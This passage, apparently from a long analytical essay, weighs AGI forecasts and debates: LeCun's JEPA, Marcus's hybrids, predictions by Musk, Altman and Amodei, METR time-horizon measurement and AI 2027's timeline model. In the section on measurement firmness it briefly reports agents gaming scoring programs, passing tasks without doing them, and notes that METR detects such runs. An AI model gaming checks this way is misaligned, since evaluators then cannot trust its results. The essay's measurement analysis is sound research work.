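Experience alone doesn't produce a child's efficiency either. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares its author's driving lessons with the training of Waymo's self-driving cars. She practised for 50 hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair because she had spent years watching the world before she first drove. Those years help the case made by defenders of language models, who think of pre-training as similar preparation for later practice.

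Brown, like Scott Alexander, compared the training of language models with evolution. He also pointed out that the models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that more data and computing power would stop helping. LeCun replied that token prediction works because a vocabulary is finite. A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but not to every possible next moment of a video, because there are infinitely many. He said that attempts to learn how the world works by predicting pixels had failed for twenty years.

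Brown and LeCun could both be right, because most of Brown's evidence comes from mathematics and most of LeCun's from the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) reports that he called them "completely helpless" in the physical world. Someone whose definition of AGI covers only cognitive work on a computer could agree with him about the physical world and still expect language models to reach AGI.

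### Predicting an abstract state

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose that x is a video up to now, a is an action, and y is what comes next. A network called an encoder, E, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, the predictor P, then tries to predict the description of y from the description of x and the action. Training reduces the distance D between the predicted description and the real one:

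loss = D(P(E(x), a), E(y))

A model that predicts pixels has to account for every detail. If a robot pushes a glass off a table, the model has to predict the shape of every splinter. A JEPA model can leave the splinters out of its description and predict only that the glass will fall and break. Language models also use abstract internal representations, as the experiments on Othello-GPT and Claude showed, but pre-training scores them on the exact token that comes next, while JEPA measures the error in the abstract description.

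This freedom means the encoder could give every video the same description, which would make prediction trivial and teach the model nothing, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent it. A low loss is also harder to interpret than a language model's, because the system partly determines what it has to predict. A better test is whether the descriptions are useful for other tasks.

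One such test is controlling a robot. The robot can use the predictor to compare several actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, moved particular objects on command although it had never seen them before. This suggests that the model had learned something general about how objects behave. Moving those objects is much simpler than clearing a table, however, and Transformer describes planning with such models as limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

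LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). The company wants to build world models that predict the results of actions in many areas, in theory including non-physical ones. LeCun wants machines to plan the way a manager plans a product launch in a new country, by breaking the goal into steps and those steps into smaller ones. The robot result doesn't yet show that predicting abstract descriptions of video will help with this kind of planning.

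The companies that build language models are also working on world models. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for large generative models that simulate the world, and developers already use world models to produce realistic images and train self-driving cars. These successes weaken LeCun's argument that generating the details is hopeless, although a realistic picture doesn't prove that a model has the physics right. If a language model could use a world model as it now uses a search tool, better world models would support the foundation claim.

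### Combining networks with symbols

Gary Marcus favours hybrid systems that would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic that a person can read. The Decoder presents this as a way to make systems more reliable, since Marcus thinks networks trained on statistical prediction imitate patterns of language without grasping cause or logic.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* offers some evidence that explicit search can solve some ARC puzzles efficiently. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's ARC competition, the combined system scored 31.53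 percent on the competition's leaderboard, which they say is better than either system alone. The paper is self-published, and both scores leave most of the puzzles unsolved.

Astra has built something similar for itself. When ARC Prize's testers gave it a place to run code, for each game it wrote programs that read the board, searched for moves and checked its predictions against what happened. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. Marcus could fairly say that the system needed symbols to do this well, but Astra wrote the symbolic part itself, so a hybrid of this kind can have a language model at its core.

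Sutskever, who expects a new age of research, has not committed to any of these designs. Transformer observes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Sutskever's complaint about poor generalisation predates Astra's results, which counter it only for small games with fixed rules.

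## The forecasts that AGI would arrive in 2025 or soon after

While Sutton, LeCun and Marcus were explaining what language models lacked, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, were suggesting that AGI might be only a year or two away. Journalists often made their statements sound firmer than they were.

### Musk's forecast and Marcus's bet

In April 2024 Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Quartz quotes a looser version from the same conversation, in which Musk said that if AGI means being smarter than the smartest human, it would probably come "in the next year", then added, "Like within two years". He thought AI would need about five years to outdo all of humanity working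 together with computers.

A month later Logan Kilpatrick, head of product at Google AI Studio, asked Musk how long it would be until AGI. Musk replied "Next year", without hedging or defining AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029. He attributed faster progress to an easing shortage of chips. More chips let companies train larger models sooner, but that brings AGI closer only if larger models are enough to achieve it, which is disputed.

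Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than humans by the end of 2025, and a chief executive offered to bet $10 million. Musk is not known to have accepted either bet. Marcus also objected that computers have been "smarter" than people in some ways for decades, so he and Musk would have had to agree on a test first. Musk would have lost on any test that covered the whole range of human abilities, including storing new memories.

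### What Altman said about 2025

In November 2024 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, ended an interview with Altman by asking, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" Altman answered "AGI" and said he was excited for that. He then repeated the question and said he was most excited about having a child. Futurism (2024) and *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* (Robb, 2024) both took the reply to mean that AGI would arrive in 2025.

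Some evidence supports reading it as a forecast. The question "What's to come?" invites a prediction, and Altman had just said that OpenAI knew for the first time what to do and that progress would be much faster than people appreciated. But the transcript of the interview, Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, contains stronger evidence against that reading. Earlier in the interview, he said that building an AGI would "still take a huge amount of work" and that "it'll take a while". He also described OpenAI's five levels of AI (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation), and by his account the company had only just reached the second, with its reasoning model o1. A few days before Futurism's report, he had said on another podcast that within five years people would say the AGI moment "came and went", which allows for any date up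 to 2029.

He was therefore more likely expressing enthusiasm than forecasting that AGI would arrive in 2025. But he had answered "AGI" to a question about 2025, so people understandably took it as a prediction for that year.

Altman's next statement, a blog post of January 2025, was more careful. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that 2025 "may" bring the first AI agents that "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. He gave a date only for the agents. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two claims and reported that he expected AGI in 2025. The headline also equated AGI with superintelligence, which Altman had described as OpenAI's next aim after AGI.

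Rumours then spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. On 20 January Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and told people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Taken literally, this rules out only the following month, but it would be odd for someone who expected AGI by December to write it. In a Bloomberg interview that month he called AGI a "sloppy term", according to the Marketing AI Institute. His claim to know how to build it is therefore hard to check, because he didn't say which traditional understanding of the term he meant.

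### Amodei's window

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), said it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. His definition, which he repeated in a later essay, is unusually detailed and demanding. It requires a system that:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing
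- can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as a keyboard, video and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people
- works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks
- can run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

It doesn't need a body, but it must be able to operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. A system could do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, and still fall well short of this standard.

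He explained his reasoning a month later on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said models had progressed from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate, and were starting to reach that of a PhD. Anyone who "eyeballs" this rate would expect powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, he said, but he added that it might still not happen.

Over the next year, people repeated the forecast with more certainty. Lockwood, in a collection of AGI predictions, writes that Amodei "expects superintelligence" as early as 2026, which presents a possibility as an expectation. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also made his earlier forecast sound firmer, recalling that he had written that powerful AI would come in 2026 or perhaps 2027.

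Amodei's forecast also moved later. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which meant 2027 or 2028. He told Patel that he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three years. He was about 90 percent confident that it would come within ten years, but later in the interview he said 95 or 99 percent, so these numbers are rough.

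| Forecast | Standard | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: probably around the end of 2025, or within two years | Smarter than the smartest human | Wrong |
| Marcus, April 2024: offered $1 million that this would not happen by the end of 2025 | To be agreed | Right, but no known bet |
| Musk, May 2024: AGI "next year" | Not stated | Wrong by any demanding standard |
| Amodei, October 2024: possibly as early as 2026 | Powerful AI | Nobody has shown a system that meets the whole definition; later dates still allowed |
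| Amodei, November 2024: 2026 or 2027 if the trend continues | Powerful AI | Open |
| Altman, November 2024: "AGI", when asked about 2025 | Not stated | Probably not a forecast |
| Altman, January 2025: first agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Materially change companies' output | Partly right |
| Musk, late 2025: xAI might reach AGI in 2026, or within a couple of years | Not stated | Not shown for 2026; later dates still allowed |
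| Amodei, January 2026: AI may do most or all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | From start to finish | Due by January 2027 |

Some researchers argue that AGI already exists under looser definitions, but those definitions would not make Musk's forecast for 2025 correct, because his standard was the smartest human.

### Whether agents joined the workforce

Altman's claim about agents is worth judging separately, because it could be true without AGI. The best evidence for it comes from programming. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by January 2026 AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei said at that month's World Economic Forum meeting that some of his engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. By his account, Anthropic's annual revenue also rose from about $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10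 billion during 2025. Customers evidently found the models useful, but revenue doesn't measure how much more they produced with them.

The effect on output was much smaller than the share of code suggests. Amodei told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent in February 2026, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier, which he said was too little to notice. The share of code can be much larger than the speed-up because programming is only part of the job. If writing code takes a quarter of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project takes 0.75 + 0.25/3, or 83 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 20 percent.

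People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on software they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but their output fell by about 20 percent. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to deceive itself about this, and that its frequent model releases showed its productivity. That is reasonable for one company with unusual expertise, but it doesn't show that a typical company gained as much. Patel was still hiring people to pick clips from his transcripts, a job at which he now rated language models 7 out of 10.

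Agents did start doing real work in 2025, mostly in software. Altman also predicted that they would materially change companies' output, which is true of a few companies at best. Even at Anthropic, the gain was small for most of 2025. The forecast was reasonable, since Altman had written "may", but what it described was far from AGI.

### What the insiders had seen

None of the three men published detailed calculations like those in the essay series *Situational Awareness* or the scenario *AI 2027*. Their confidence rested partly on results that outsiders could not see. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted by Cyber Daily, reported in January 2025 that OpenAI staff had told friends they were "jazzed & spooked" by recent progress. He thought the reason might be the improvement from the model GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3, which he compared to AlphaGo's steadily rising rating. He also speculated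 that OpenAI might have reached the point where its next models, o4 or o5, could automate AI research.

Branwen's evidence was second-hand, and OpenAI's researchers were more cautious. Noam Brown, who worked on its reasoning models, called o1 a new way of scaling but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". The staff may well have been right to be impressed, since reasoning models went on to make large gains in mathematics and programming. Outsiders who dismissed the excitement as empty hype were wrong. But Branwen's inference that OpenAI might be about to automate its own research went well beyond what his sources had reported.

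Altman's evidence for a similar leap was weaker. He told Tan he had expected the step from agents to innovators to need new ideas, but a few demonstrations had changed his mind. In one, a team at a hackathon combined o1 with design software, and the system kept changing the shape of a wing until it had a competitive amount of lift. A computer can score lift, so this resembles the practice problems on which reinforcement learning works well. The demonstration provides little evidence about whether a model can decide which scientific questions are worth asking.

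All three also expected scaling to keep working. Altman said OpenAI's founders had a "religious level of belief" in it before they had the data. Amodei had written in 2017 that computing power, data, training time and an objective that can keep scaling matter far more than clever techniques, and he told Patel that reinforcement learning was now following the same pattern as pre-training. On mathematics contests, for instance, scores rise with the logarithm of training time. If each doubling adds five points, going from 60 to 90 points takes six doublings, or 64 times as much training, which could be too expensive even if the trend holds.

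Reports in late 2024 claimed that this scaling had hit a wall, but progress over the next two years is evidence against them. Still, predicting AGI from the trend requires a scale that includes AGI. Amodei's scale runs from high school to a PhD, with no obvious next grade. Each grade describes what a model can answer, while a person with a PhD can also spend years on one problem and learn from failed experiments.

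The reason Amodei gave in 2026 was a feedback loop, in which models write code and do research that produces better models sooner. A 20 percent speed-up would shorten two years of work to 20 months. The loop would have to become much stronger to make the difference between powerful AI arriving in 2027 and arriving in 2035, and Amodei expects it to become that strong.

### Privileged knowledge and commercial interest

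Insiders usually see new models only months before everyone else. Amodei said his confidence came partly from how "even the next few months of models" were shaping up. Such knowledge helps insiders forecast the next release, but it helps less with forecasting models two years ahead, which don't exist yet and which insiders have to extrapolate to like everybody else.

Privileged knowledge hasn't led insiders to agree on a date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has access to models comparable to Amodei's but has been more cautious. He put the chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50 percent, and told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he was still on about the same timeline. He and Amodei agreed that coding was advancing remarkably. Hassabis thought science would be harder because results often need experiments. He also thought models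 might lack one or two ingredients, such as the ability to come up with a new theory. Amodei had a little doubt about tasks that can't be checked automatically, but believed skills were already carrying over to them. They therefore disagreed mainly about how well the training generalises, and seeing a model a few months early can't settle that.

All of these men also gain if people believe AGI is near. Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI when he made his April 2024 forecast, and he discussed the possibility of AGI in 2026 with xAI's staff while telling them that funding was going well. Gizmodo argues that what he says about AGI depends on what helps his companies. That may be true, but he could also have made the same forecasts at the same times sincerely, since someone who expects AGI soon would want to raise money for it.

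Commercial interest alone also does not explain the differences well. Hassabis has a similar interest but gives a later date, and Altman's January 2025 post dampened expectations that were useful to OpenAI.

A bias can arise without anyone being dishonest. Altman told Tan that OpenAI said from the beginning that it would pursue AGI, when most of the field thought the goal was crazy, and that the announcement attracted people who liked the idea. Those people believed in AGI before there was any revenue to protect, which counts against the charge that they invented the belief to sell products. But their agreement is weak evidence, because the company had selected people who agreed. Altman also acknowledged that "you're always too impressed with your own work" when judging a model before its release.

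A company's spending is harder to fake than its public statements. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" so soon. Amodei answered that companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year from $10 billion, he said, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought computing power on that assumption and revenue came to $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was also less sure how quickly customers would pay for powerful AI than that someone would build it. This caution is consistent with a 50/50 hunch but would be hard to reconcile with near-certainty about the year, which he hadn't claimed.

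### What a missed date shows

One wrong forecast is limited evidence against a forecaster who said "probably". Suppose such forecasts come true 60 percent of the time for a well-calibrated person and 10 percent of the time for an overconfident one, and that Musk was beforehand equally likely to be either. After one miss, the probability that he is overconfident is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent. After three independent misses, it is 92 percent. Musk had also said for years that self-driving Teslas were close, planned a flight to Mars by 2024, and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late. These cases involve different technologies and aren't fully independent, but together they are a good reason to give his forecast for 2026 little weight.

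Amodei's statements are harder to score. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in 2026, that won't refute "as early as 2026", and a 50/50 hunch can turn out wrong without having been a mistake. It is more useful to check whether his predicted dates keep getting later. If he still says "one to three years" in 2028, readers will no longer be able to infer a date from the phrase.

A missed date is weaker evidence about the technology. Someone in 2024 might have given AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 40 percent for 2026 to 2030, and 40 percent for later or never. When 2025 ended without AGI, the two remaining possibilities were equally likely, so the chance for 2026 to 2030 rose to 50 percent. Someone who had given 2025 an 80 percent chance should not just rescale the remaining probabilities, because such a clear failure is a reason to doubt the whole forecasting method. Neither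 miss shows that progress has stopped. During 2025, the best agents' 50 percent time horizon on METR's tests rose from about one hour to nearly five.

A forecast can also come true and have less effect than expected. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had happened, but he had assumed that a system that good would automate much of white-collar work. Amodei also forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. He says this came true at Anthropic and some other companies, and that many people had wrongly taken it to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers.

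## Forecasting AGI by extending measured trends

Amodei was extending a trend by eye when he said that models were moving from high-school level towards a PhD. Other forecasters have published their calculations. They extend the trend of a quantity that has grown steadily and choose a level at which they expect AGI or something close to it. The arithmetic is simple, so most disagreement is about whether the quantity measures the right thing and how long it can keep growing.

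### Loss and effective compute

The oldest of these trends is the falling loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if model size and data grow together, the loss falls as a power of the training compute, C, which is the total number of calculations in training:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that they fitted to their experiments. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a longer formula with separate terms for parameters, data and the loss that no predictor can remove. By their constants, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, should have a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the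 data would need about a hundred times the compute, and its loss would be about 1.81.

Those two numbers don't show what the larger model can do. On a geometric average, it gives the correct next token a probability about 13 percent higher. That gain could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from much better guesses on a few difficult tokens, such as the culprit's name in a detective novel. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, but found some abilities hard to predict.

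Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to connect compute with abilities in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted factors of ten in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(efficiency gain)

A training method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as using ten times as many chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that physical compute and efficiency each contributed about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold growth, per year. He estimated that effective compute, which combines the two, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude by the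 end of 2027, with five as his best guess. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes such as giving models tools and more time to think, which would turn chatbots into something like remote workers. This prediction has held up well, since reasoning training and agents arrived soon afterwards. The comparison to school grades is weaker, because the compute figures don't show that the step from high-school student to researcher is as large as the step from preschooler to high-school student, or that a system with no lasting memory belongs on that scale. Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. Saying that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall requires a scale on which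 every step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and he argues that no measure of AI ability has this property.

Aschenbrenner admitted that the inputs could not keep growing at this rate for long. Companies can raise spending on a training run from millions of dollars to billions much more easily than from billions to trillions. His argument therefore implies that AGI is more likely to arrive in the 2020s than in an average later decade, and that progress will slow afterwards if it hasn't arrived.

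### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces school grades with a unit people understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR first pays people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

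P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent imply that b is about 1. The curve then gives the model a 20 percent chance of completing a task that takes a human about four hours.

A 50 percent horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't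 count as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The estimated growth rate depends on which years are included. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months.

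### From 16 hours to a year of work

In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings away. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings away. Counting from 1 April 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
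| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates are for a 50 percent success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) gives the same model's 80 percent horizon as four hours. Starting from four hours adds two doublings, which makes the dates about six, eight or thirteen months later, depending on the doubling time.

The calculation looks precise, but it assumes a great deal:

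- The starting figure is right. An error of a factor of two moves every date by one doubling time.
- Horizons keep growing at the chosen rate. The choice of rate alone moves the work-year by two years.
- What holds for software tasks with automatic scoring also holds for other work.
- A system that can do a year-long task is an AGI or nearly one, although none of the main definitions mentions a task length.
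- Neither companies nor governments deliberately slow development down.

The assumption about AGI could be wrong in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that many tasks inherently take a year. It is nearly impossible to divide the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a team can feasibly divide a month-long project, and it nearly always can and should divide one that takes several person-years. It seems to her that most very large software projects might be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers, without first reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours.

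Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that grasp might take two months. She thinks it might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap to run and patient enough to document far more than human teams do, but she is unsure how far this will go. If agents remain weak at learning on the job, that would matter most here, because written records would have to replace what a human team remembers.

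Forecasters can also estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which lets forecasters compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports that the index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Naam, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Together, these figures imply about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

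This agrees with METR's trend but is only partly independent evidence, because forecasters derived the conversion from models that METR had already measured. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index in this way. He estimated that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite when it measured Mythos Preview.

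### How firm the measurements are

Much of the uncertainty comes from the shortage of long tasks. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wider again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra reports that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

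Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found in March 2026 that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A few failures on very easy tasks make the usual curve shallower, which widens the gap between the two horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses a more flexible relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but the exponential trend treats these tenfold gains as equal. As a result, it probably overstates how fast models improved while their horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

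The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data.

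Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying the program that scores a task without doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find these runs, and several people then decide how to score them. There are only 186 runs on long tasks (31 tasks with six attempts each), so decisions about a few dozen can noticeably change a frontier model's horizon.

The growth is still there despite these problems, but we can't infer much from the difference between a 12-hour model and a 16-hour one. Any error in the latest estimate also carries over in full to a forecast that starts from it.

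### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the lengths of those horizons were very different.

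AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how well agents do the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50 percent horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours in October, well below what METR had measured on its own tasks in the spring. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

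Naam focuses on the 80 percent horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He also concludes that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the trend in the charts.

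He is right about the level, but his claim about growth depends on which success rate is used. OpenAI's agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on two-to-four-hour tasks. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three to five months, which is about METR's rate. This is a rough calculation from four estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed. It suggests that agents were getting much better at tasks they sometimes completed, while the range of tasks they could complete almost every time grew slowly.

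The 80 percent figure is also very sensitive to problems unrelated to task length. If 15 percent of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, an update it described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations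 useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning should help least with such judgments. This is a serious problem for an extrapolation to AGI, because most demanding jobs involve deciding what is worth doing.

### How *AI 2027* arrived at its dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, turned trends like these into a month-by-month story. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, with three co-authors. Astral Codex Ten summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In that summary, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

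The dates depend mainly on when a "superhuman coder" arrives, a system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast behind the scenario estimated that arrival date in two ways. One method extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the task length that such a coder would need to handle. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the differences between the benchmark and real work. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

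In the horizon method, the forecasters gave substantial weight to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. One argument for this is that an agent that can plan and correct itself for a year may need few new skills to work for two years, whereas an agent that can work for only one minute may lack a skill it needs to work for two. If the first doubling takes four months, starting in April 2026, the horizon reaches one work-year in December 2027, compared with July 2028 under exponential growth.

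The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 percent less, then infinitely many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With T at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. That date is the same whether the starting horizon is 16 hours or one minute, so the measured horizon has little influence on the forecast. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth. titotal's objection is a strong reason not to treat the model's output as a measurement, but it doesn't show that growth won't accelerate. Cotra's point about dividing large projects is also a reason to think that the last few doublings could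 matter less than the earlier ones.

Early results fell behind the scenario. A chart of its faster-than-exponential trend put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, which a reader of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called strong evidence against the model. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes when METR first measured it that winter, but Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months after the chart's date. The forecasters later graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had put human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take until autumn 2028.

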